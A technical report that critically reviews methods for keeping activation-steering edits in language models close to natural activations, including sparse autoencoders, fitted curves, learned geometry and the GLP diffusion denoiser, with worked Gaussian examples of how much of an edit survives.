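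The SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Errors accumulating over a text couldn't explain the gap, because replacing the activation at a single token still gave more than twice the divergence of a random point at that token. Underestimated feature strengths couldn't explain it either. But when Gurnee drew 500 random points for the same token, many reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random point, while others were far worse.

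A random point is a weak control because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the later layers use. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* found GPT-2 more sensitive to movement towards other real activations than to random movement. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with an improved set of control directions and found that the divergence from SAE errors was no longer abnormally high. This removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but they still damage the model's predictions by the same amount. Correcting an edit by reconstruction adds that damage to the effect of the edit.

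Much of the error is also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Under PCA, such a function predicts the error completely. If the relation also holds for edited activations, then part of an SAE's effect on an edit resembles PCA, which removes a fixed share of the edit along each direction. The paper also found that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly as smaller ones do, so a larger SAE may not help much where the correction is worst.

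The usual reconstruction score, R², can hide all this. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log and so fairly weak evidence, reports a case in the middle layers where R² improved with increasing scale while reconstruction preserved the model's behaviour less well. R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. If the error rises from 10 to 50 while the variance rises from 100 to 1,000, R² improves from 0.90 to 0.95 although the error is five times as large.

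### Cleaning the steering direction instead

An SAE can also improve an edit before it is applied. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) address the problem that a steering direction picks up incidental properties of the texts used to compute it. They encode activations from texts with and without a concept, then score each feature by the difference between its average strength in the two groups, divided by its variance within them. They multiply the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leave the rest unchanged, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. They then compute a steering direction from these altered activations in the usual way, either as a difference of averages or with a linear probe (a classifier whose weights serve as the direction).

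Although the authors call this denoising, it removes nothing. Since the decoder is linear, the new difference of averages works out as

v_new = v + (m − 1) Σ Δzⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected features and Δzⱼ is the difference between a feature's two averages. The old direction v is still there in full, with its accidents, but the selected features outweigh it when m is large. Zhao and colleagues tried values of m from 10 to 100.

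They tested the method with 50 prompts per concept on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25 and Google's Gemma-2-2B at layer 20. The table gives the Llama results. Each figure is the percentage-point increase, compared with no steering, in the share of outputs that went in the desired direction.

| Concept | Linear probe | Probe with SAE | Difference of averages | Difference with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
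| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Myopic reward (preferring immediate gains) | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

The paper reports gains of 4 to 16 percent, but its table shows gains of 2 points (corrigibility, with the difference of averages) to 16 points. Average topic relevance, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by less than 0.2 for both methods.

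All twelve comparisons favour the SAE version, which is unlikely to be pure luck, but the size of the gains is uncertain. With 50 prompts, one output changes a score by 2 points. Both versions had the same steering strengths to choose from, but the SAE version also had up to 35 combinations of k and m, and the main text mentions no separate prompts for choosing among them. If the same 50 prompts were used for both tuning and testing, the score for the best setting would overstate how well it works.

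Zhao and colleagues also amplified the features they had not selected. Success generally fell as the amplification grew, which supports their explanation, though in some cases it hardly changed. None of this shows whether the steered activations are more typical, and a large enough α will still take them off the manifold.

### Moving along a fitted curve

If natural activations lie along a curve, an edit can stay on the manifold by following it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried this on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and on similar tasks for months, letters and ages. They worked with the activations of the last prompt token at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B.

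They first reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average the activations that share a correct answer, which gives seven averages for the weekdays. They then fit a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) that passes exactly through these averages. A single coordinate c gives the position s(c) on the curve. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they move c in equal steps from one day to the other, decode each position into 64 components, and convert these back to a full activation. The fit requires the correct answer for every prompt. For letters and ages it also requires their order, and for every task someone must decide whether the curve closes into a loop, as it does for weekdays and months.

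A straight line between two averages cuts across the inside of the loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would lie only 22% of the radius from the centre. In the experiments, steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, while steering along the curve moved it through the days in order.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

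d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when they are identical. They took the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on the output curve and added it up along the path. This total, which they call the energy, is low when the outputs stay close to the curve. Steering along the activation curve lowered it by a factor of 2.7 for weekdays, 3.0 for months, 2.9 for letters and 2.6 for ages.

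The measure somewhat favours the method. The output curve is interpolated between answers, so a gradual shift from Tuesday to Wednesday counts as natural whether or not any prompt produces it, while a sudden jump counts as unnatural even though it starts and ends at natural outputs. A second experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than the straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The curve therefore reflects something about how the model turns activations into answers, though the match is loose for ages.

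The method also extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long sequences of words from a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, with one word for each square, and fitted a surface with two coordinates to the resulting activations. Moving along one coordinate changed the vertical position in the grid and left the horizontal position almost unchanged. This is direct evidence that the edit changed little else, but only for the one other variable that the surface describes.

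### Learning the geometry from outputs

Fitting a curve is impractical when nobody knows the order of the values. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replace the curve with a geometry-aware generative autoencoder (GAGA), a design that others had developed for gene-expression data. Its encoder learns to place two activations far apart when the model's outputs for them differ, and close together when the outputs agree. More exactly, the distance between two codes should equal

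(1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

where p and q are the output probabilities over a list of relevant words, such as the seven weekdays, plus one entry for everything else. Training needs this list but no correct answers, no order and no decision about loops. The experiments still use labelled averages as the start and end of each path.

The trained encoder defines a new measure of length. A small step counts as long if it changes the code a lot, and almost any other step has a length near zero. An optimiser starts with 50 points on the straight line between two averages and adjusts them to make the total length as small as possible. In the best-performing version, these points are full activations with 4,096 coordinates, and Oozeer and colleagues insert them directly. Because no decoder produces the points, they are not confined to the surface that the autoencoder learned. Oozeer and colleagues also tried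 encoders limited to the same 64 principal components, in 22 configurations on weekdays and months, and none of those steered the model better than a straight line.

The table lists the energy from both papers, and lower values mean more natural outputs. Values are comparable only within the same paper, because the two papers use different prompts and interventions.

| Task | Line, Wurgaft and colleagues | Curve, Wurgaft and colleagues | Line, Oozeer and colleagues | Curve, Oozeer and colleagues | GAGA, Oozeer and colleagues |
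|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

GAGA's outputs were much more natural than the alternatives' for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. On ages, its path passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the fitted curve. Oozeer and colleagues point out that their line and curve barely changed the model's outputs, which makes it easy to keep them close to natural ones. On weekdays, inserting the activation from the end of the path made the target day the most likely answer in only 29% of cases, compared with 76% for GAGA.

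That last comparison doesn't measure the effect of geometry, because every path to Friday ends at the average for Friday. The probability at the end depends only on how much of the activation the experimenter replaces. GAGA replaced all 4,096 coordinates, while the line and the curve replaced only the part inside the 64 components, so the line and the curve have identical success at the end on every task. Oozeer and colleagues call the advantage "partly an architectural choice", but at the endpoint it must be entirely due to that choice.

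The same difference could explain the more natural weekday paths. Testing this would require a comparison with a straight line between full activations, which the paper leaves to later work. For weekdays, the paper does compare GAGA with the geometry it approximates, computed exactly by differentiating through the model's last layers. The two sets of points differed on average by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This is not necessarily strong support for the learned encoder, because both searches began at the same straight line and would agree just as well if neither moved far from it.

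### Content outside the fitted surface

How much of the activation is replaced also matters in Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison of steering along a curve with steering in a straight line. When they steer along the curve, they keep the part of the original activation outside the 64 components, but their straight-line steering replaces the entire activation. Steering along the curve might therefore look more natural simply because it keeps more information from the prompt.

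The preserved content is unlikely to explain the gain on the weekday and letter tasks. The 49 weekday prompts span at most 48 directions around their average, and the 48 letter prompts at most 47, so 64 components should capture those activations completely. Both methods would then replace the whole activation, and the gain would have to come from the path. For months, with 84 prompts, and ages, with 909, some of the gain could come from the preserved content. The number of prompts may also explain why the curve failed for Oozeer and colleagues, who rephrased the 49 weekday questions to get 1,029 prompts. With that many prompts, 64 components probably captured less of what determines the answer.

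Steering replaces an activation's values in all 64 components with those of a point on the curve. "Four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday" are both Friday, but their activations differ. After both are steered to Sunday, their 64 components are identical, so any difference between the questions in those components is lost. This hardly matters in either paper's experiments, which stop once the model gives the answer as its next word. It could matter for a model that has to keep writing, or for concepts such as refusal, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

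Adding only the difference between two positions on the curve, h + s(c₁) − s(c₀), would keep each prompt's own deviation from the curve, much as adding ε back does with an SAE. But if the curve bends between the two positions, the same deviation can mean something different at the new one. On a circle, a deviation that points outwards at one position points along the circle a quarter of a turn later, so keeping it unchanged would push the activation towards a different day.

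## Denoising edited activations with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to natural activations, which requires it to learn which activations are common. Unlike an autoencoder or a fitted curve, it doesn't need a description of natural activations chosen in advance. To correct an edited activation, researchers add noise to it and use the model to remove the noise.

### What a denoiser learns

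Let x be a natural activation and x̃ = x + σε a noisy copy of it, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Tweedie's formula writes the posterior mean, the guess at x with the smallest expected squared error, as a correction to x̃:

E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

Here p_σ is the density of noisy activations. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score, points in the direction where the density rises fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the formula as a step of size σ² along the score, so the best denoiser moves a noisy activation towards higher density. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) credits Robbins with first reporting the formula in 1956, and applies it to estimates that look large partly by luck.

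The derivation is short. The density p_σ is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each natural activation x and weighted by p(x). The gradient of a bump at x̃ is the bump itself times (x − x̃)/σ². Adding up these gradients and dividing by p_σ(x̃) turns the weights into posterior probabilities, which gives

∇ log p_σ(x̃) = (E[x | x̃] − x̃) / σ²

Researchers add noise to natural activations and train a network to recover the originals. The network's corrections approximate σ² times the score, where σ is the noise level, so it can learn the shape of the distribution without computing any densities. The best correction depends on the noise level, so diffusion models take that level as an extra input, as *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains. This avoids training a separate network for each level.

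The denoiser moves its input towards higher density under the distribution of noisy data, which *Random Walks with Tweedie* (2024) distinguishes from the distribution of clean data. The difference matters when there is a lot of noise. For example, if a signal is −1 or 1 with equal probability, noise with standard deviation σ = 1 merges the two peaks into one centred on 0, and the best denoiser moves an observation of 0.9 to 0.72, away from the nearest clean value of 1. With σ = 0.1, the peaks stay separate and the same observation moves to 1.00. Diffusion models therefore remove heavy noise in many small steps and recompute the direction after each one.

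### Flow matching

GLP, the model in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, uses a kind of diffusion called flow matching. Training mixes a natural activation z₀ with pure Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

As the noise level t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, with the constant velocity ε − z₀. The network û receives the mixture and t, and training minimises the squared error of its velocity prediction:

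loss = ‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

Each training example has its own random noise and a value of t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network can't predict the velocity exactly, because many pairs of activation and noise produce the same mixture, so it learns the average velocity over those pairs. Since ε − z₀ equals (z_t − z₀)/t, this average is

û = (z_t − E[z₀ | z_t]) / t

This is the posterior mean again, in a different form. To remove noise, the sampler moves from t to a slightly lower level t′:

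z_t′ = z_t + (t′ − t) û(z_t, t)

A single step from t to 0 would return the posterior mean. This causes the same blurring that undid the edit in the four-point circuit at every strength. Small steps avoid it. In the example with −1 and 1, suppose the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.1. One step gives 0.20, which is not a natural value. Nineteen equal steps with an exact denoiser give 1, because each move towards 1 makes 1 a more probable origin, which makes the next move larger.

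### GLP's design and training

GLP is a deep multilayer perceptron, a stack of feedforward blocks with no attention between tokens. Each block follows the feedforward design of Llama 3 and adds its output to a running vector. The noise level scales the gates inside each block. The running vector is twice as wide as the activation, so for Llama 8B it has 8,192 entries. In early experiments, Luo and colleagues found this extra width critical to the quality of the generated activations.

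The training data came from one billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Luo and colleagues ran documents of up to 2,048 tokens through the language model and recorded the residual stream at a middle layer (layer 7 of Llama 1B, layer 15 of Llama 8B) for every token except each document's opening marker. GLP treats each activation as a separate, unlabeled example.

They trained four GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on Llama 1B and one with 3.4 billion parameters on Llama 8B, making one pass through the data for each. The longest run took 5.6 days on a single A100 GPU, which is little compute by the standards of language-model training. Still, the largest GLP for Llama 1B has more parameters than Llama 1B itself, although it models only one of the language model's sixteen layers.

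### Correcting an edited activation

The correction has five steps:

1. Edit the activation: h′ = h + αv.
2. Standardise each coordinate: a = (h′ − m)/s, where m and s are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over natural activations.
3. Mix the result with random noise: z = (1 − t)a + tε, with t = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise in small steps, from t = 0.5 down to 0.
5. Undo the standardisation: h* = sz + m.

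Luo and colleagues set the number of steps to 20. Their printed pseudocode counts 20 noise levels including both ends, so it makes 19 updates, each a full pass through GLP. For Llama 8B, GLP has 3.4 billion parameters, so 19 passes take about 65 billion multiplications per corrected token, roughly eight times as many as the language model uses to process the token.

The noise is heavier than "0.5" may suggest. Dividing the mixture by 1 − t gives

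a + [t/(1 − t)] ε

so at t = 0.5 the noise in each coordinate is as large as that coordinate's whole natural spread. A single coordinate would be hard to recover from this. GLP can do much better because an activation has thousands of related coordinates, and together they still identify most of its content.

Standardising treats the coordinates separately, so it doesn't adjust the noise for correlations between them. Suppose two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.99. Along the direction in which they differ, natural activations have a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the noise at t = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 1. The noise hides almost all of the activation's content along that direction, and GLP must reconstruct it from the rest of the activation. How much of an edit survives therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

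### Where the method comes from, and what t does

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced this procedure for images. A user paints a scene in rough coloured strokes, and the method adds noise to the painting, then denoises it with a diffusion model trained on photographs. The noise hides the unnatural flat strokes but leaves the overall layout visible, so the model adds realistic detail to that layout. Diffusion models normally generate images from pure noise, and the new idea was to start from an intermediate noise level instead.

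Raising the noise level made the images more realistic and less faithful to the painting. At 0 the method returns the painting, and at 1 it returns a random realistic image. Meng and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable paintings. These values don't transfer directly to GLP, because SDEdit's schedules for mixing signal and noise differ from GLP's.

The loss of faithfulness is easy to calculate in the example with −1 and 1. An exact denoiser that takes enough steps sends every positive mixture to 1 and every negative one to −1. An unedited activation of −1 therefore comes back as −1 with a probability of 99% at t = 0.3, 84% at t = 0.5 and 67% at t = 0.7, and otherwise comes back as 1. The loss should be smaller for real activations, since their content is spread over many coordinates.

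In the same example, a lot of noise is unnecessary because the exact denoiser returns a natural value at every t above 0. A trained network is less reliable because it was trained only on mixtures of noise with natural activations, and a strongly edited activation with little noise resembles none of them. Adding more noise makes the mixture look more like the training data. Meng and colleagues prove that if the network's score never exceeds a fixed size, then with high probability the output stays within a certain distance of the input, and this distance grows with the noise level. If the nearest realistic image is further away than that, the method can't reach it without more noise. They give the example of an all-white picture, which needs a high noise level.

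The noise level is easier to choose for images than for activations. In a stroke painting, the user's intention is mostly in the coarse layout and the unnatural part is mostly in the fine detail, so noise removes the unnatural part first. In steering, the same added vector αv causes both the intended change and the damage, so noise doesn't necessarily hide the damage first. A user can also look at an image and ask for more realism or more faithfulness, which is how Meng and colleagues suggest choosing the level in interactive use. Luo and colleagues instead used t = 0.5 for their steering experiments.

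The two methods also differ in when they add noise. SDEdit adds fresh noise at every denoising step, so with an exact score its output is a posterior sample given the noisy input. GLP adds noise only once and then denoises deterministically, so its outputs vary as posterior samples do but are not exactly posterior samples. SDEdit also has an extension that keeps a chosen part of the image unchanged, while GLP's published algorithm denoises every coordinate.

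### Do generated activations resemble real ones?

Nobody can judge an activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. This distance compares two samples through their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The floor in the table below is the distance between two samples of real activations, which is above zero because the samples are finite.

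| Source of activations | Parameters | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations (floor) | none | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.1 billion (1B), 1.0 billion (8B) | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Smallest GLP for Llama 1B | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | not trained |
| Largest GLP for Llama 1B | 3.3 billion | 0.53 | not trained |
| GLP for Llama 8B | 3.4 billion | not trained | 5.93 |

GLP generated activations from pure noise, which is harder than reconstructing real activations as the SAEs did, yet its outputs were closer to the real distribution on both models. On Llama 1B, the largest GLP's distance above the floor was 0.31, compared with 1.77 for the SAE. The margin was much narrower on Llama 8B, where the distances were 3.33 for GLP and 4.31 for the SAE. The two SAEs come from different groups and differ in size, which may partly explain the narrower margin.

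The Fréchet distance can't detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. A signal that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, just like a standard Gaussian, so the distance between them is zero even though a Gaussian draw is almost never −1 or 1. For the same reason, a Gaussian fitted to real activations should score close to the floor, and so beat GLP without having learned any curves, clusters or gaps in the data. A good score is therefore necessary for a good model but is weak evidence that the model has learned the manifold.

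Luo and colleagues also plotted generated and real activations along their first two principal components. The two sets looked alike with about 20 or more sampling steps. But SAE reconstructions also looked like real activations in this kind of plot, and two components show little of a 4,096-dimensional space.

A further complication is that the Fréchet distances come from 1,000 steps, whereas the correction uses 20. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained GLPs on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and found that with few steps the distance mostly reflects errors from coarse sampling. Coarse sampling is less of a problem for the correction than for generation, because the correction starts halfway, so its steps are half as large as those of a 20-step run from pure noise.

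### Do reconstructed activations work in the language model?

In the other main check, Luo and colleagues replaced real activations with reconstructions and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. GLP isn't trained to reconstruct, so they produced the reconstructions by running the correction algorithm on unedited activations with t = 0.5 and 20 steps. They did this for every token except special markers in 2,048 sequences of up to 128 tokens. The table gives the increase in the language model's loss.

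| Method | Llama 8B base model | Llama 8B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.1976 | 0.2224 |
| GLP | 0.0513 | 0.0860 |

On the base model, GLP raised the loss about a quarter as much as the SAE did. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 5% with GLP and 22% with the SAE. This is a good result given how much noise the procedure adds, and it's direct evidence that GLP can recover most of what the later layers need. The paper suggests that SAE reconstructions are further off the manifold because SAEs sacrifice accuracy for sparsity. GLP's reconstructions could also be closer to the originals, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

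GLP and the SAE were both trained on the base model's activations, and both did worse on the chat model. The paper calls the decline minor, but the increase in loss was about two thirds larger for GLP and an eighth larger for the SAE. GLP still did clearly better than the SAE. The paper's persona-steering experiments use the chat model, so they rely on a GLP trained on slightly different activations.

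The comparison with the SAE also depends on t. With t close to 0, GLP would return almost exactly the original activation and cause no damage, and with t = 1 it would return an unrelated one. The figure of 0.0513 is informative because it was measured at t = 0.5, the level the steering experiments also use.

A correction can pass both checks without preserving edits, because neither check includes an edited activation. For example, a map could return every natural activation unchanged but replace anything unusual with a randomly chosen natural activation. It would reach the floor on the Fréchet distance and cause no increase in loss, but it would delete every edit that moved an activation off the manifold.

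### Checks on edited activations

Hinjos and Urcelay tested the correction on edited activations, using GLP's training loss to measure how unusual an activation is. The loss is high when GLP predicts the velocity badly, which happens for activations unlike those in its training data. Real activations from ESM-2 had a loss of 0.869. Steering towards hydrophobicity (a tendency to repel water) raised it to 1.743 at the highest strength, and one correction with t = 0.7 reduced it to 0.944. The correction removed more than 90% of the increase at every strength.

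This shows that the correction works as intended by GLP's own measure. However, GLP both produced the corrected activation and scored it, so any region that GLP wrongly rates as typical would score well. A separately trained density model would provide a better test.

They also ran the correction without steering. In each of 30 rounds, they masked a tenth of a protein's amino acids and let ESM-2 choose new ones, with or without correcting its activations. Without correction, hydrophobicity rose by 0.35 in proteins that started low and fell by 0.28 in those that started high, so both groups moved towards the middle. With correction, it rose in both groups, by 1.15 and 0.54 respectively. The correction itself therefore raised hydrophobicity, by 1.77 standard deviations of its spread across proteins. The corresponding shifts were −0.70 for instability and −0.20 for charge.

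This collateral change occurs even without an edit. A model can reproduce the overall distribution fairly well and still push activations towards those most typical under the model. Repeating the correction for 30 rounds at t = 0.7 probably made the shift larger than one pass at t = 0.5 would have. But small shifts could also accumulate when a language model generates text one token at a time, because each corrected token influences the next.

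### How quality improves with compute

For the GLPs trained on Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues fitted the relation between training compute and loss as

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of floating-point operations, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss with unlimited compute. It is above zero because even a perfect model can't tell exactly which activation and which noise produced a mixture.

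The formula gives a loss of about 0.76 at the compute used for the largest GLP, about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Always predicting a velocity of zero would give a loss of 2, and the best prediction for independent Gaussian coordinates would give π/2, or about 1.57. GLP has therefore learned a lot about how the coordinates depend on one another, although some of that may be ordinary correlation that a fitted Gaussian would also capture.

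Halving the remaining gap of 0.24 takes about 60 times as much compute. If the longest training run was that of the largest GLP, this would mean roughly 340 days on the same processor, which is feasible for a large laboratory. It is less certain that lower loss would keep improving the corrections, because Luo and colleagues showed that steering improved as the loss fell only for the range of losses they tested.

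The constants also depend on the network that supplies the activations. Hinjos and Urcelay report an exponent of 0.056 for ESM-2 and contrast it with 0.169 for Llama. Their exponent appears to describe the whole loss, since a power law with no constant term through their smallest and largest runs has an exponent of about 0.055. The Llama exponent describes only the part of the loss above 0.52. The gap is smaller when the Llama formula is also approximated by a power law with no constant term, which gives an exponent of about 0.1 over the compute range of the protein runs. Hinjos and Urcelay say that their range is too short to estimate the constant and that their fit is only descriptive.

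### Limitations that the authors name

GLP models each token's activation independently, so corrected activations at neighbouring tokens may be incompatible. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together, which would require attention or some other connection between positions.

Each of the main GLPs also covers only one layer, so a researcher who edits a different layer needs another model. Luo and colleagues tried a single GLP for all 16 layers of Llama 1B, with the layer number as an extra input. On the middle layer, its Fréchet distance was 0.66, modestly worse than the specialised model's 0.55. GLP still does not cover other internal quantities, such as the outputs of individual attention heads.

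The third limitation matters most for preserving an edit. GLP receives only the noisy, edited activation, not the clean activation h, even though the experimenter has already computed h. GLP must therefore infer whatever the noise hides, including original content that the edit didn't touch. Luo and colleagues suggest giving the model h as an additional input. This could reduce how much GLP has to infer, but the model would also have to learn when to depart from h, since copying it would undo the edit.

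*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids the random noise differently, using a flow model that takes a text description as input. It runs the flow backwards from the original activation, part of the way towards noise, under a description of the current behaviour, and then forwards under a description of the desired one. If the two descriptions were identical and the steps exact, this would return the original activation unchanged. The method replaces the steering vector instead of correcting its result. It needs training examples with descriptions (about 270,000 in the paper), whereas GLP learns from unlabelled text.

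## How much of an edit survives denoising

If activations are Gaussian and the denoiser is perfect, an exact formula gives the fraction of an edit that survives. Real activations aren't Gaussian, but the formula indicates which edits denoising is most likely to remove, and small examples show how correlations and clusters affect the result. The numerical examples in this section and the application of published solutions to activation edits are this report's own.

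### The retained share for Gaussian activations

Suppose that natural activations, standardised as for GLP, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Along one of its principal directions they have variance λ. Mixing an activation with noise at level t gives a value z with variance

S(t) = (1 − t)²λ + t²

The posterior mean of the clean value is (1 − t)λz / S(t). Substituting this into the denoiser's velocity, (z − posterior mean)/t, gives

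û = z · [t − (1 − t)λ] / S(t)

The term in brackets is half the rate at which S changes with t, so z changes in proportion to √S, and z/√S stays constant during denoising. At t = 0, S equals λ. Denoising therefore multiplies z by √λ/√S(t). An edit of size δ enters the mixture as (1 − t)δ, so the retained share is

R = (1 − t)√λ / √((1 − t)²λ + t²)

Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, derive the factor √λ/√S for a change made to a partly denoised sample. The factor here has an additional 1 − t because the edit is made before noise is added. Their solution also covers directions in which natural data don't vary (λ = 0), where a perfect denoiser removes the edit completely at any noise level above zero.

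| Noise level t | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

At t = 0.5, the level Luo and colleagues use for steering, denoising leaves an edit almost intact if natural activations vary widely along its direction, but removes most of the edit if they vary little.

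The original activation loses its own details at the same rate. If h is its value along the direction, the complete result is

h* = R(h + δ) + √(1 − R²) · √λ · ε

where ε is the random noise from the mixing step. The last term replaces whatever the first term loses, so unedited activations come out with exactly their natural variance. A comparison of means and covariances, such as the Fréchet distance, would find nothing wrong. Yet at λ = 0.01 and t = 0.5, 99% of the output's variance along that direction is new random content.

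The formula applies to a deterministic sampler like GLP's. SDEdit's sampler is stochastic and, if exact, draws from the posterior, so its outputs average to the posterior mean. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) gives the shrinkage of that mean as λ/(λ + σ²), for noise of standard deviation σ added to an unscaled activation. Mixing at level t corresponds to σ = t/(1 − t), so the shrinkage equals R². At t = 0.5, the stochastic sampler therefore keeps on average 50% of an edit when λ = 1 and 9% when λ = 0.1, compared with 71% and 30% for the deterministic sampler.

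For an edit along a single principal direction, R doesn't depend on the edit's size. On average, denoising then changes the edit as much as lowering the steering strength from α to Rα would, but it also replaces some of the original content. If activations were Gaussian and every steering vector pointed along a principal direction, researchers could therefore use a lower steering strength and skip the denoiser. Any advantage of denoising has to come from shrinking an edit's components by different amounts, or from non-Gaussian structure in the activations.

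### Which edits point in rarely used directions

Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so the principal variances also average 1. If activations concentrate their variance in a few directions, most directions have a λ well below 1. For example, if a tenth of the principal directions have variance 9.1 and the rest have 0.1, a random edit spread evenly over all of them keeps only about 41% of its length at t = 0.5.

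If a steering vector is the difference between two class averages, natural activations must vary along it to some extent, because some tokens belong to each class. When a share p of tokens has the concept and the averages are a distance D apart, the difference between the classes adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the averages. With D = 3, the added variance is 2.25 for a concept present in half of all tokens and 0.09 for one present in 1%. If nothing else varied along that line and it were a principal direction, the Gaussian formula would give retained shares of 0.83 and 0.29.

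Whether an edit counts as rare depends on the denoiser's training data. GLP learned from web text, where a persona that researchers want to elicit may be rare. Denoising could therefore shrink an edit towards such a persona, even if the language model represents the persona well.

### Correlated variables

Most edits have components along several principal directions, and denoising shrinks each component by a different factor. This rotates the edit as well as shortening it. For noisy Gaussian data with covariance matrix Σ, *On the universal structure in deterministic generative diffusion* (2026) gives the deterministic denoising path in matrix form. Applied to an edit vector δ, it becomes

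δ* = Σ^½ (Σ + σ²I)^(−½) δ,  with σ = t/(1 − t)

Take two variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An experimenter adds 2 to the first and leaves the second alone, so the edit is (2, 0). Natural activations have variance 1.8 along the direction (1, 1), in which both variables rise together, and 0.2 along (1, −1), in which one rises and the other falls. The edit contains equal amounts of both:

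(2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1)

At t = 0.5, the first part keeps √(1.8/2.8) = 0.80 of its size and the second keeps √(0.2/1.2) = 0.41. Adding them back together gives

0.80 · (1, 1) + 0.41 · (1, −1) ≈ (1.21, 0.39)

The intended change has shrunk by about 40%, and the second variable has risen by 0.39 even though the edit didn't change it. If the first variable encoded sentiment and the second formality, steering towards happier text would also make the text somewhat more formal.

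In return, the result is more typical. Starting from the average activation, the raw edit ends up 3.3 standard deviations away after adjusting for the correlation, while the denoised edit ends up 1.5 away, leaving out the random term. The correction is incomplete because the denoised edit has the first variable 1.21 above average and the second only 0.39 above, whereas natural activations with the same first value have the second 0.97 above average.

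Denoising preserves more of an edit that follows the correlation. Adding (2, 1.6), which changes the second variable by the amount that normally accompanies the change in the first, gives about (1.52, 1.36), so the first variable keeps 76% of its change instead of 60%. An edit of (2, −2), which opposes the correlation, keeps 41% of its size.

An experimenter who knows Σ could adjust the edit in advance to compensate for the denoiser's effect. At t = 0.5, an edit of (3.70, −1.20) comes out as (2, 0). But this restores the atypical displacement that the denoiser was supposed to correct. In the Gaussian case, no noise level above zero preserves the full size of this edit while removing the displacement that made it unusual.

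### Clustered activations

Many variables in a language model are closer to categories than to continuous quantities. Suppose natural activations form two narrow clusters of equal size at −3 and +3 along some direction. As in the earlier example with −1 and 1, the deterministic denoiser sends every positive mixture to +3 and every negative one to −3.

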